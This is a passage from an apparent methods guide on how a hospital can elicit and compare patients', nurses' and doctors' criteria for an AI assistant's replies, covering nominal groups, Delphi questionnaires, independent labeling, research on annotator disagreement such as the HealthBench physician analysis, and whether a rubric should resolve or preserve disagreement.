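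It makes sense to follow the translation result when differences between raters are a nuisance and only the ranking of the systems matters. It would be the wrong design for the hospital, because you can't see disagreement about a draft that has only one label. The hospital can instead have its twelve participants label all 20 drafts, pick the three or four on which the groups seem to differ most, and send only those to a larger sample of patients, nurses and doctors. The larger sample should not include the original twelve, because their labels determined which drafts were picked.

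## Comparing and combining the three methods

The hospital could hold a meeting, send out questionnaires or have people label drafts, but it may not have time to do all three thoroughly. Since the 1970s, researchers have compared nominal groups and the Delphi method with each other and with ordinary discussion. These trials are of limited use to the hospital because they don't include independent labeling and most used questions with right answers.

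### Trials that counted ideas or measured accuracy

In 1974, Van de Ven and Delbecq published the trial most like the hospital's task. *Consensus development methods, and their use in clinical guideline development* (Murphy, Black and colleagues, 1998) describes the trial, in which 60 groups defined the job of a student dormitory counselor. Twenty groups used the nominal group technique, 20 used a two-round Delphi by post, and 20 simply talked. Each group mixed students, housing administrators, teaching staff and academic administrators.

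The nominal and Delphi groups did about equally well, and both produced more ideas than the discussion groups. Members of the nominal groups were the most satisfied, while Delphi participants were about as satisfied as members of the discussion groups. The researchers who ran the trial had invented the nominal group technique, which is a reason for some caution about the results.

In a 1984 trial by Erffmeyer and Lane, groups ranked items by how useful they would be for surviving on the moon, and the researchers compared the rankings with those of experts. The Delphi groups, which exchanged rankings and reasons over five rounds, came closest to the experts. The nominal groups did worst, behind both ordinary discussion groups and groups given instructions on how to reach agreement.

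Murphy and colleagues looked at seven trials that compared nominal groups directly with Delphi. Nominal groups did better in one, Delphi did better in two, and there was no difference in the other four. Nominal groups did better than ordinary discussion in five of ten trials and worse in one. They tended to do better when a facilitator ran the meeting and followed the original procedure closely, so the hospital should be wary of skipping steps to save time.

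Delphi has the better record on accuracy. A 1999 review by Rowe and Wright found that it was more accurate than ordinary groups in five studies and less accurate in one. It was also more accurate than a simple average of separate estimates in 12 studies and less accurate in two. *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* (Graefe and Armstrong, 2010) reduces the count against ordinary groups to three to one by leaving out two papers that did not measure accuracy on numerical questions.

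Their own experiment found only small differences, small enough to be due to chance. They divided 227 students into 44 groups and had them estimate ten percentages, such as the share of Americans aged 65 or over in 2000. The average error was 5.6 percentage points for Delphi, 5.9 for nominal groups, 7.1 for prediction markets (in which people bet on the answers) and 7.2 for ordinary discussion.

The students liked the nominal groups best. Those in the Delphi groups reported the most disagreement, but also the most confidence in their group's answers. Graefe and Armstrong point out that visible disagreement may be useful, because decision-makers can see from it that the answer is uncertain.

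Participants' confidence is less useful. In *A Test of the Nominal and Delphi Techniques*, Boje and Murnighan (1978) had 324 students answer four questions three times each. One question asked for the diameter of Jupiter, which is about 87,000 miles. The Delphi groups' average estimate rose from about 96,000 miles to 173,000, while their average confidence across all four questions rose from 3.52 to 4.21 on a seven-point scale. People who worked alone also became more confident, so part of the increase probably came from answering the same questions repeatedly.

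### Questions without a right answer

When twelve people guess the diameter of Jupiter, some guess too high and others too low, so averaging cancels some of the errors. But if eight people want replies of 70 words and four want 220, the average of 120 is no more correct than 70 or 220. A method that improves estimates may not help the hospital understand this disagreement.

Few trials have used questions that depend on values. In a 1994 trial summarized by Murphy and colleagues, Hornsby and colleagues asked groups how much pay four jobs deserved. Compared with what members had proposed individually, the nominal groups chose considerably lower pay, the discussion groups chose higher pay and the Delphi groups did not change. The trial had only seven groups per method, but it suggests that the choice of method can influence the answer. Members were also more satisfied with Delphi than with nominal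 groups, the reverse of what the students in the other trials reported.

*A comparison of formal consensus methods used for developing clinical guidelines* (2006) reports a larger trial, in which 213 family doctors and mental health professionals in England rated how appropriate four treatments were for three conditions. The nominal groups rated two of the treatments more favorably than the Delphi groups did. They also ended closer to consensus, but the discussion can't explain the whole difference, because they had already been closer in the first round, when everyone answered alone by post.

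The Delphi results were more reliable than the nominal group results, with kappas of 0.88 and 0.89 compared with 0.41 and 0.65. Both sets of results agreed with the research evidence about equally well. According to the paper, nominal groups gave a better understanding of why people disagreed. It suggests combining the methods.

People may also agree in a vote without being committed to the result. In *Effectiveness of Nominal and Interacting Group Decision Processes*, Souder (1977) tested three procedures with nine planning teams of research and marketing staff. Ordinary discussion produced neither statistical consensus nor what Souder calls integration, a team spirit of collaboration and joint commitment. The nominal procedure produced consensus without much integration, and a combination of nominal work and open discussion produced both. Nine teams are weak evidence, but the result fits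 the suggestion by Scheibe and colleagues that some people only appear to agree.

None of these trials measured how accurately a method captures a disagreement about values. To test this, researchers could record everyone's views privately, run the method, and see whether someone who read only the final report could tell who disagreed with whom and why. For now, the hospital has to choose mainly based on what each method requires people to do.

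### The three methods side by side

| | Nominal group meeting | Delphi questionnaires | Independent labeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people provide | Criteria and a private ranking | Ratings of criteria over several rounds, with comments | A label for each draft, with a reason |
| Anonymity | Others hear the ideas but don't see the votes | Participants don't know who gave which answer | Raters don't see each other's labels |
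| Time | One meeting of about two hours | A month or more | About an hour per person for 20 drafts |
| Main cost | Getting everyone together at once | Staff work between rounds | Finding enough raters to compare groups |
| Disagreements that show | Different priorities | Opposing views and the reasons for them | Different judgments of the same draft |
| Disagreements that stay hidden | Opposition to a criterion, if people can only give it points | Different uses of a criterion that everyone accepts | Disagreement about qualities on which the drafts don't differ |
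| Typical failure | A critic or senior person sways the final vote | People drop out or go along with the majority | Someone reduces the labels to a majority answer |

The best reason to combine the methods is that they mostly miss different disagreements. Labeling can reveal that people who voted for the same word meant different things by it, but labels alone could mislead the hospital. For example, if every draft had a friendly tone, the labels wouldn't show how much friendliness matters to the patients.

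### A sequence for a small team

A product team can combine labeling with a nominal group meeting in a week or two. Participants should label the drafts before they meet, because afterwards their labels would partly reflect what they had heard. For the hospital's twelve participants, the work might look like this, with estimated times:

| Step | Time per person | Support for the step |
|---|---|---|
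| Write criteria alone from a patient's message | 15 minutes | Several trials, though they mostly measured the number or quality of ideas |
| Label 20 drafts, then revise the criteria | 75 minutes | Small studies of how people revise criteria, and judgment about the order |
| Share criteria at separate tables, clarify them together and vote privately | 60 minutes | Trials of the whole procedure, with mixed results |
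| Discuss the three or four drafts that most divided the groups | 40 minutes | Judgment |
| Vote privately again | 10 minutes | One experiment in which criticism changed votes |

This takes each person 3 hours and 20 minutes, or 40 hours for all twelve. Three facilitators would need about two hours each for the meeting, and an organizer would need perhaps two days to prepare the drafts and write up the results. A team could halve the 40 hours by using six participants, but with only two people from each group, it would have more trouble telling whether a disagreement came from their professions or their personal tastes.

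No trial has tested the discussion of contested drafts, but it gives people something more specific to argue about than whether replies should be "complete". A doctor can point to the warning sign missing from the short reply about swollen ankles, and a patient can explain why they would have stopped reading the full one. The organizer should record both explanations even if nobody changes their vote.

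Murphy and colleagues grade their advice by how well research supports it. They found clear evidence that reports should include the spread of opinions as well as the average, and that leaving out people with extreme views can greatly change the result. They found limited evidence for trying to reduce the influence of high-status members. Their advice to use a good facilitator rests on experience and common sense, although the trials in which nominal groups did well are consistent with it.

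### A sequence for a large or public panel

With a hundred or more people, one meeting is impossible, and the hospital also needs questionnaires. The meetings could come before or after the questionnaires. *Searching for consensus among physicians involved in the management of sick-listed workers*, a Belgian study, started with meetings. Its 74 doctors met in eight nominal groups, each from a single branch of the profession. The researchers then ran an anonymous Delphi across the branches because they expected conflicting opinions and thought some doctors might not speak freely face to face.

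Other projects send out the questionnaires first. *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting consensus studies, gives the example of a Delphi with many participants, followed by a nominal group that finalizes the recommendations. It also says that no method is a gold standard.

*Development of a core outcome set for clinical trials* (Al Shaker, Barry and Hughes, 2025) illustrates a risk of finishing with a small meeting. The study sought agreement on what researchers should measure when testing ways to help older people take several medicines correctly. Three Delphi rounds, with 57, 53 and 50 people, reduced 13 possible outcomes to seven. Ten experts then discussed the seven in two online meetings of about two and a quarter hours each.

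One of the seven was patient and carer satisfaction. At least 80 percent of the Delphi panel had rated it critical, but the experts in the meetings voted nine to one to remove it. One of their reasons was that satisfaction reflects how people receive a treatment program more than whether it works. But the Delphi panel had included only three or four members of the public, and the meetings had none, so nobody in the meetings could answer from a patient's point of view.

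The voting rule also had the odd effect of keeping cost-effectiveness on the list although six of the ten experts had voted against it. Consensus in favor of an outcome required at least 80 percent of votes for it and no more than 15 percent against, so even a vote of eight to two counted as no consensus. The researchers had decided to keep every outcome without consensus.

It makes more sense for the hospital to hold separate meetings first. *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning* (OBrien, 1978) describes an experiment in which experts and ordinary health service users drew up health plans in separate nominal groups. The experts' plans were higher quality and the users' were more innovative, but the experts found the users' plans unacceptable. If patients and doctors write their lists separately, the doctors can't reject an unfamiliar idea before it reaches the questionnaire. None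 of these projects compared the two orders, so this is a judgment.

For the hospital, the sequence could have four steps:

1. Hold six nominal group meetings, two each for patients, nurses and doctors, with seven people in each. Participants write criteria and label 20 drafts beforehand, then share, clarify and rank the criteria. This takes 42 people about two and a half hours each.
2. Merge duplicate criteria, keeping the original wordings, and pick the four drafts that most divided the groups.
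3. Send two rounds of questionnaires to 90 other people, 30 from each group. In the first round they label the four drafts, rate the criteria and give reasons. In the second they see each group's ratings and reasons, and rate the criteria again. Each round takes about half an hour.
4. Report the results for each group, including any criteria on which the groups remain divided.

The plan involves 132 people and about 195 hours of their time. If each group starts with 30 people, it can lose nine and still have the 21 needed to detect a difference as large as 70 percent against 30 percent. Al Shaker and colleagues lost only seven of their 57 participants, but OBrien mentions a study that lost about 80 percent. The hospital should track dropouts separately for each group, since uneven losses would change the overall percentages.

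Patients may also be the hardest to recruit. Al Shaker and colleagues invited 18 members of the public to the Delphi and only one agreed, although three more joined through other contacts. At that rate, the hospital would have to invite 540 patients to get 30. Its own patients would probably respond more readily than strangers, but it should test this with a small batch of invitations before setting dates.

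Two rounds take at least 30 days, according to McMillan and colleagues, and recruitment, meetings and analysis could bring the total to about four months. Four months may be optimistic, since *Limitations to Work-Related Functioning of People with Persistent “Medically Unexplained” Physical Symptoms* used a preliminary round, two rounds by email and one meeting, and ran from January to September 2015.

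The second questionnaire should show everyone the results for all three groups. McMillan and colleagues note that in the few Delphi studies with both patients and professionals, patients saw only other patients' answers. This protects patients from pressure, but in the hospital it would also stop them from learning why doctors want longer replies. A study that OBrien cites gives some support for reporting by group. It found clusters of people with consistent opinions and concluded that analyzing these clusters would be more informative for decision-makers than the overall result.

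If the hospital still wants a final meeting, it should invite people from all three groups and ask them to explain the remaining disagreements. Attendees could correct a misleading summary or suggest clearer wording, but they shouldn't be able to remove a criterion that one group in the larger panel strongly supported.

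## Finding out why people disagree

The hospital now knows that its patients and doctors disagree about short replies, but it doesn't know why. A clearer definition could settle the matter in minutes if the doctors have misunderstood what the patients mean by "brief", but it won't help if they understand the word and worry that patients will miss a warning. A group that tries the wrong remedy may also decide that a disagreement can't be resolved before anyone has dealt with its cause.

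### Six causes, with a test for each

Briggs, Kolfschoten and de Vreede (2005), in *Toward a Theoretical Model of Consensus Building*, list five kinds of difference that can stop a group from committing to a proposal. Chiang and colleagues adapted the list for disagreements about criteria in MultEval. People who label outputs can also make mistakes, which brings the number of causes to six:

| Cause | Example | Test | Remedy |
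|---|---|---|---|
| Rater error | A nurse clicks "fail" on a draft she meant to pass | Show her the label and her reason again a few days later | Correct the label |
| Unclear wording | "Complete" means every warning sign to a doctor and every question answered to a patient | Ask each person for a reply that only just meets the criterion | Define the word or split the criterion |
| Missing information | A doctor doesn't know that a nurse will phone the patient that day | Give everyone the same facts and ask again | Share the facts and check that they are reliable |
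| Different expectations of how a criterion works | A nurse thinks a word limit will remove repetition, and a doctor thinks it will remove warnings | Apply the limit to real drafts and compare the results with the predictions | Discuss the assumption that turned out wrong |
| Different goals | A patient wants a quick answer, and a doctor wants a record of the warning | Ask whether any fact would change their minds | Look for a reply that serves both goals |
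| Different taste | One patient likes a friendly greeting and another finds it fussy | Ask what would go wrong if the other version were sent | Compromise |

Briggs and colleagues provide the five definitions and most of the remedies. The tests are suggestions, and nobody has validated them as a set. Briggs and colleagues derive their theory mostly from assumptions about how people pursue goals and leave the experiments to future work.

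Their most useful idea is that people make two judgments about a proposal: what will happen if the group adopts it, and whether that would be good for them. The hospital can ask about these separately. If a doctor and a patient both expect a 120-word limit to remove some warnings, but only the doctor minds, they probably have different goals. If they expect different results, it makes more sense to look first at the wording, the facts and their assumptions about how the limit would work.

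Different goals cause trouble only when they can't all be met. A patient may want short replies because reading is tiring, and a nurse may want them because patients confused by long replies phone her. Their goals differ, but both can support the same length limit.

Briggs and colleagues use "taste" to mean simple liking, such as preferring bright packaging to muted colors, while Chiang and colleagues use it for differences in value priorities, which could include a doctor putting safety above convenience. The table uses the older meaning, simple liking, because it would be odd to treat a dispute about safety like one about colors.

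### How reliably people can identify the cause

Chiang and colleagues tested whether two people would recognize the same causes. They had GPT-5 write 40 proposed changes to the criteria for a mental health chatbot. Two members of the team then decided independently which of the five differences each proposal reflected. Afterwards they discussed their answers until they agreed, and the researchers compared a smaller model's answers with the agreed ones. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for each difference:

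| Difference | The two people, before discussion | Model given only the names | Model given definitions and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 0.48 | −0.58 | 0.23 |
| Goals | 0.41 | −0.16 | 0.26 |
| Mental model (expectations) | 0.07 | −0.05 | 0.54 |
| Information | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Taste | −0.09 | 0.13 | 0.28 |

The two people agreed moderately about meaning and goals, but no better than chance about the other three categories. The figures don't really support Chiang and colleagues' claim that people and the model found the same categories difficult. When given definitions and examples, the model did best on information and expectations, where the people had hardly agreed, and worst on meaning, where they had agreed most. The team had also refined its definitions while settling the labels for these 40 proposals, which may have made the model look better than it would on new ones.

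The task was harder than the hospital's in one important way, because the hospital can ask the doctor for a reason, while no real person had made these proposals. Most of the proposals came without a reason, so the two people often had to guess a motive from a change in wording. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) gives some support for collecting reasons. It found that when two annotators used the same type of reasoning, they were very likely to choose the same label.

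Even so, these results are a good reason to treat any explanation of a disagreement as a guess until a remedy based on it has worked. If the hospital thinks people disagree because they lack information, it should give them that information, keep everything else the same, and see whether their answers change.

A simpler classification may be enough to start with. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the annotators. The hospital would ask whether to fix the patient's message, fix the question it gave the raters, or fix neither because the raters themselves differ.

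### How researchers came to study disagreement

For decades, people who built labeled datasets mostly assumed that each item had one correct label, and discarded disagreement as noise. *Position* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) describes how that view changed. Aroyo and Welty challenged it early on in their 2015 article *Truth Is a Lie*, which disputed seven "myths" about annotation. They argued that disagreement can come from ambiguous content, incomplete guidelines and differences between annotators, as well as from carelessness.

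In 2019, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that people disagree systematically on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Researchers had once considered this task objective. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) cites the study as evidence that disagreement can be a reproducible signal rather than random error.

*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) introduced the current term, *human label variation*, for plausible differences between labels, as opposed to mistakes. Plank prefers "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right. "Variation" fits when a doctor and a nurse label a draft differently but would each accept the other's label. It fits less well when the doctor thinks a reply is dangerous and the patient wants that reply.

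Researchers still need to separate variation from error. Xu and colleagues define an error as a label given for an invalid reason, such as carelessness, a misunderstood instruction or a faulty interface. *VariErr NLI* (2024) describes a way to look for such labels. Four annotators labeled 500 pairs of sentences and explained each of their 1,933 labels in one sentence. In a second round, they judged whether the explanations were valid.

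The hospital could do the same with the reasons its twelve participants wrote for their labels. It would remove the names, mix up the reasons and ask the participants a week later which ones they accept. If a nurse rejects her own reason, her label was probably a mistake. If she accepts both her own reason and a doctor's reason for the opposite label, the draft may have two defensible labels.

### What people disagree about when they compare AI answers

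In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which people compared pairs of AI answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four people, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000, each judged by three to five. They counted a pair as disputed if people preferred different answers, unless everyone had at most a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39 percent of pairs were disputed, compared with 24 percent in HelpSteer2. Some people strongly preferred one answer while others strongly preferred the other in 11 percent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

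Zhang and colleagues developed ten categories by reading 100 disputed pairs from each dataset:

| Source of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
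| The model's stated inability to do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Whether to answer or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160 percent because a pair could belong to several categories. Length was the most common category in both datasets, so the hospital's dispute about brevity is an ordinary one. In one example, someone asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and people disagreed about whether a 356-word answer was better than a 53-word one.

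Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotator error. Xu and colleagues attribute less than 25 percent of the disputed cases to annotator error alone. But the last row of the table covers false statements and other faults in the AI's answers, and not every disagreement about a fault involves an annotator error. An annotator may have missed the fault, which is an error, or may have noticed it and thought it minor, which is a judgment. So the true share of annotator error could be lower than 14 or 24 percent.

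It could also be higher. The two answers don't show whether someone clicked the wrong button, so a researcher who later looks for an explanation may notice that one answer is longer and take that as the reason. Three of the researchers tested the categories on 50 more pairs from each dataset. Their agreement was fairly good, with alphas of 0.68 and 0.62, but they could all make the same wrong guess about why somebody preferred an answer.

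These alphas are higher than those for most of the causes in MultEval's list, probably because seeing that two answers differ in length is easier than working out why someone objects to the difference. The ten categories are mostly topics of disagreement. Two people can disagree about length because of a slip, a vague instruction, a missing fact or a real conflict of goals, so once the hospital has found the topic, it still has to find the cause.

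### Whether a person's differences last

If raters differed only at random, there would be no causes to find. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, tested whether annotators differ consistently by training software to recognize which of the four annotators in the *VariErr NLI* data had written a label and explanation. After they reduced the influence of the sentences' subject matter, the software identified the annotator 57.3 percent of the time from a single annotation, compared with 25 percent for guessing, and 96.4 percent of the time from the average of 50 annotations by the same person.

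Writing style accounts for part of this. For example, one annotator wrote longer explanations than the others, and style features alone gave 50.2 percent accuracy from a single annotation. But the annotators also used the labels differently, with one choosing "neutral" most often and another "contradiction". The result covers only four people per dataset. It suggests that the hospital would learn much more about a doctor's views from all 20 of the doctor's labels than from any one of them.

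Other work suggests that broad labels such as "doctor" may explain less of the disagreement than how a particular person reacts to a particular draft. *Who and What?* (2026) found that individual differences on certain items may explain more of the variation than either the annotators' characteristics or the items alone. In a case study, *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found that annotators had stable tendencies and that some pairs consistently agreed or disagreed.

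Part of a judgment can also be more stable than the rest. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels. When the expert repeated the work months later, the boundaries were in much the same places but many labels had changed. One reader is very weak evidence about people in general, but a nurse who reviews the same draft twice could similarly notice the same fault both times and fail the draft only once.

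### Disagreement among physicians in HealthBench

The largest study of disagreement in a situation close to the hospital's uses the medical benchmark HealthBench. For part of the benchmark, physicians judged whether AI answers met particular criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes 60,896 of these judgments, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case consisted of a conversation, an answer and one of 34 criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of the cases.

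To see where the differences came from, the researchers gave each judgment a value of 1 if the physician thought the answer met the criterion and 0 otherwise. They then divided the variance, a measure of how much these values differ, into three parts:

judgment = overall average + physician's effect + criterion's effect + remainder

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
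| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The physician's effect, meaning how readily a physician generally says that answers meet criteria, hardly mattered. When the researchers removed the votes of seven unusual physicians, the share of disputed cases fell by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion's effect mostly reflects how easy each criterion is to meet. It predicted whether an answer would pass much better than whether physicians would disagree, and accounted for only 3.6 to 6.9 percent of the variation in disagreement.

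Borgohain and Mariathas tried to explain the remainder and mostly failed. No two medical specialties differed reliably in how often physicians disagreed. Criteria with more evaluative language led to slightly more disagreement, but the language explained only about 1 percent of it. A model using features such as length and wording predicted disputed cases only slightly better than chance, and one using the meaning of the text did no better than chance. Physicians tended to agree about clearly good and clearly bad answers and to split on borderline ones. This is partly arithmetic, because an answer's pass rate can only be near half if people disagree about it.

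### Missing context and medical ambiguity

One of the few clear patterns concerned missing information. Physicians had separately classified some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. *Reducible* uncertainty comes from problems that more information could fix, such as missing context or an ambiguous question. *Irreducible* uncertainty means that medicine has no clear answer.

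| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Share disputed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds of a dispute are the share of disputed cases divided by the share of undisputed ones. Reducible uncertainty multiplied them by about 2.55:

(0.280 / 0.720) / (0.132 / 0.868) ≈ 2.55

For irreducible uncertainty, the odds ratio was 1.01 (95 percent confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25), or practically no difference. Physicians can agree that the evidence is unclear and that a good answer should state this. But when a message leaves out the patient's age or dose, each physician may imagine a different patient.

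A separate set of labels shows the same pattern. Physicians disagreed on 35.3 percent of cases that lacked enough context and 25.8 percent of cases that had enough. But nobody added the missing facts and asked the physicians to judge the same cases again, so the cases that lacked context may have differed in other ways. The three types of uncertainty together also explained only 3.4 percent of the variation in disagreement. Supplying context is a promising first remedy, but most of the disagreement would probably remain.

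### Why the physician's small share does not rule out values

The 2.4 percent doesn't show that personal values barely matter, partly because all the raters in the study were physicians. If the hospital had asked only its four doctors about the short reply to the patient with swollen ankles, all four would have failed it and the hospital would have recorded no disagreement. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that different pools of annotators can disagree strongly about individual items, even when the disagreement doesn't show in a small ranking of models.

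A second problem is that 94.1 percent of cases had exactly two raters. When one physician says yes and the other says no, there is no majority or minority, and nobody can tell whether a third physician would have sided with people of similar views.

The most important reason is that the remainder includes each physician's reaction to each case. This can hide a conflict of values, as the two replies about swollen ankles show. Every patient passed the short reply and failed the full one, and every doctor did the reverse. Each of the eight people passed exactly one reply, so nobody was more lenient than anyone else. An analysis like the one for HealthBench would therefore attribute none of the disagreement to the rater and all of it to the remainder, even though the disagreement is entirely between patients and doctors.

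Some of the remainder is also chance. No physician judged the same HealthBench case twice, so the researchers couldn't tell lasting reactions from momentary ones. They cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined biopsies with borderline abnormal cells repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53 percent of the time. From this they suggest that chance might make up 20 to 40 percent of the remainder, but this is a guess based on a different task.

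The physicians were also judging whether answers met criteria that somebody had already chosen. Two of them could agree that a reply lists the urgent symptoms and still disagree about whether a patient needs the list. The hospital has this second kind of disagreement, which the physicians' judgments could not have recorded.

### Which disagreements discussion settles

Once the hospital has a likely cause for a disagreement, it could ask the people involved to discuss it. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, studied when discussion resolves disagreements. They recruited 316 online workers for two tasks: deciding whether product reviews were sarcastic, and deciding whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place. Workers first answered alone. Groups of two or three who disagreed then discussed the case in writing,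 and each member privately chose a final answer, which could be "irresolvable".

Groups were less likely to agree when their members blamed the disagreement on a subjective case, a fuzzy definition or contradictory evidence. In the researchers' model, the odds of agreement when everyone in a group called the case subjective were about a ninth of the odds when nobody did. The same comparison gives a little under a quarter for each of the other two reasons.

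However, workers gave these reasons after the discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because they had just failed to agree about it. The result for fuzzy definitions also doesn't necessarily contradict the advice that unclear wording is easy to fix, because the workers could not rewrite the definition. Those judging sarcasm complained that they had no instructions on what counted as sarcastic, while some in the other task settled their differences by rereading the definition of "lived in". The hospital's participants should be able to change a criterion while they discuss it.

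Discussion helped most clearly where there was a right answer. In the task about people and places, workers who discussed their disagreements became more accurate. Two smaller comparison groups, of 26 and 24 people, did not detectably improve. One saw how others had voted but did not discuss the cases, and the other only reconsidered their own answers. When groups settled a case, they were more likely to choose the correct answer if they blamed the disagreement on missing context, and less likely if they thought the case needed more expertise. For example, patients could discuss a drug interaction and still agree on the wrong answer.

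Schaekermann and colleagues also conclude that their procedure discouraged people from following the majority. Groups that began split two against one adopted the majority's answer about half the time. But the other half includes groups that never agreed, so this result doesn't show how often one person persuaded the other two. The workers also had a reason to agree, because they could earn a bonus if the whole group chose the correct answer.

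In the later paper *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) measure ambiguity and disagreement separately for each item. They collect more context for ambiguous items and use discussion to produce new guidelines where people disagree. This seems sensible for the hospital too, because if a message is missing facts, people could spend most of a meeting guessing what they are.

Discussion may still be useful when values conflict. Xu and colleagues mention a 2024 study in which a language model helped small groups find common ground on divisive political issues by turning their written opinions into shared statements. But agreeing on a statement is easier than agreeing on one reply, because a statement can be vague.

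### Testing the dispute about brevity

The hospital could model its next step on the annotation project described in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026). The researchers ran a pilot with about 50 items, which exposed ambiguities and missing rules, and revised the guidelines before five people labeled each item independently. All five labels were different for only about 1 percent of the items, which the researchers take as evidence that unclear guidelines weren't the main cause of the remaining disagreement. That evidence is weaker than it seems, because a word with two meanings would usually split five people into two groups rather than produce five different labels.

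The hospital can follow the same sequence but change one thing at a time. It starts with the patient whose blood pressure tablets make her dizzy. The eight patients and nurses prefer the short draft, and the four doctors prefer the full one. Suppose the hospital first returns everyone's reasons, as described above, and nobody rejects their own. Then mistakes probably don't explain the disagreement.

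Next the hospital looks for missing information. Several doctors have written that they can't tell whether the patient knows which symptoms are urgent. The hospital adds a line to the message saying she received a leaflet that lists them, and asks everyone again. One doctor switches to the short draft, making the split nine to three. When the twelve labeled some drafts twice without new information, about one label in twelve changed, so one switch could easily be chance. But the doctor who switched writes, "The leaflet covers what I was worried about," which makes the new information a more likely reason.

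The doctor's new answer applies only to patients who have the leaflet. If the assistant can't see who received one, it can't tell when the agreed answer applies. The hospital must then either give the assistant that information or go back to the earlier split of eight to four.

The hospital then tests the wording by splitting "brief" into "the main instruction comes in the first two sentences" and "the reply is under 120 words". All twelve accept the first. Nine accept the second, but three doctors still reject it. Everyone wanted the main instruction early, but the hospital couldn't see that while the criterion just said "brief".

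The doctors predicted that a word limit would remove warnings, and the nurses predicted that it would remove only repetition. To test this, the hospital has the assistant rewrite the full draft in under 120 words. The new draft leaves out one of the urgent symptoms, so the doctors were right about this example. The nurses still want the limit because someone will phone the patient that day. Both groups now expect the limit to remove warnings, but they still disagree about whether that is acceptable.

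Finally, the hospital asks the three doctors what would change their minds. Two say they would accept the limit if a test showed that patients remember the urgent symptoms just as well after a short reply, and the hospital can run that test. The third says no result would matter, because the reply is also the hospital's written record that it warned the patient. More information won't remove that objection, so the hospital has to decide what to do about it.

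## Resolving or preserving a disagreement in the rubric

Nine of the hospital's twelve participants now accept a 120-word limit, but three doctors still reject it. The hospital can't wait for everyone to agree before it writes a rubric, so it has to either settle the question for all replies or preserve the disagreement in the rubric. It can do either in several ways, which can produce opposite verdicts on the same draft.

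### Reasons to resolve

The manager who approves a new version of the assistant can only release it or hold it back, so the hospital eventually needs one answer. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) make a similar point about labeled data in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. A social media company needs its moderation software to apply the company's policy, whatever individual raters think of the posts, so it should give raters the policy and ask them to follow it. Röttger and colleagues call this prescriptive annotation, to distinguish it from descriptive annotation, which asks raters for their own beliefs.

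A written rule also makes someone accountable. Patients and staff can read that replies must be under 120 words, ask who chose the limit, and argue against it. They can't do that if the preference for short replies exists only as a pattern in thousands of labels.

Röttger and colleagues tested how much agreement written rules produce by dividing 60 people into three groups and having everyone label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. People who gave their personal opinion agreed with each other 74 percent of the time on average. Those with detailed guidelines agreed 94 percent of the time, although agreement doesn't make the guidelines right. Those with only a short definition of hate speech agreed 73 percent of the time, so a one-line definition of "brief" might leave the hospital's raters as divided as before.

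Some requirements shouldn't depend on a vote. A wrong dose is still wrong even if most participants like the friendly reply that gives it. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company used the views of about 1,000 people to propose changes to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others and set others aside, and it considers public input less likely to change its highest-level rules. The company also notes that participants reacted to individual conversations and didn't necessarily consider wider risks, such as large-scale political persuasion. Similarly, a patient who likes one short reply can't see how many other patients missed a warning.

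Deciding what counts as a safety requirement is the hard part. In the HealthBench data that Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed, physicians disagreed on 25.8 percent of the cases about emergency referrals, slightly more than the average for all topics. Medical expertise alone doesn't determine the correct list of safety rules, so someone has to choose the list and take responsibility for it.

Disagreements caused by mistakes are the easiest to resolve. If a nurse clicks "fail" by accident, keeping her label as a minority view would record an opinion that nobody holds.

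### Reasons to preserve

A single label can mislead everyone who uses it later. Guerdan and colleagues, for example, found that forcing people to choose one label can lead to a worse choice of judge model. Röttger and colleagues accept choosing one belief, but they object to ignoring the question of whether to do so, because they think the resulting labels neither record what people believe nor follow one rule consistently.

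In their position paper *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) argue that preserving differences between people is an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German), so the differences belong in the data even if models perform no better. Many earlier researchers wanted to keep them because they could improve performance.

This is an ethical claim, so an experiment can't settle it. It seems persuasive when a patient finds long messages exhausting and a doctor fears that a short one will leave out a warning, because both have something to lose. It is less persuasive when people prefer different greetings. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that preserving differences requires money and computing power.

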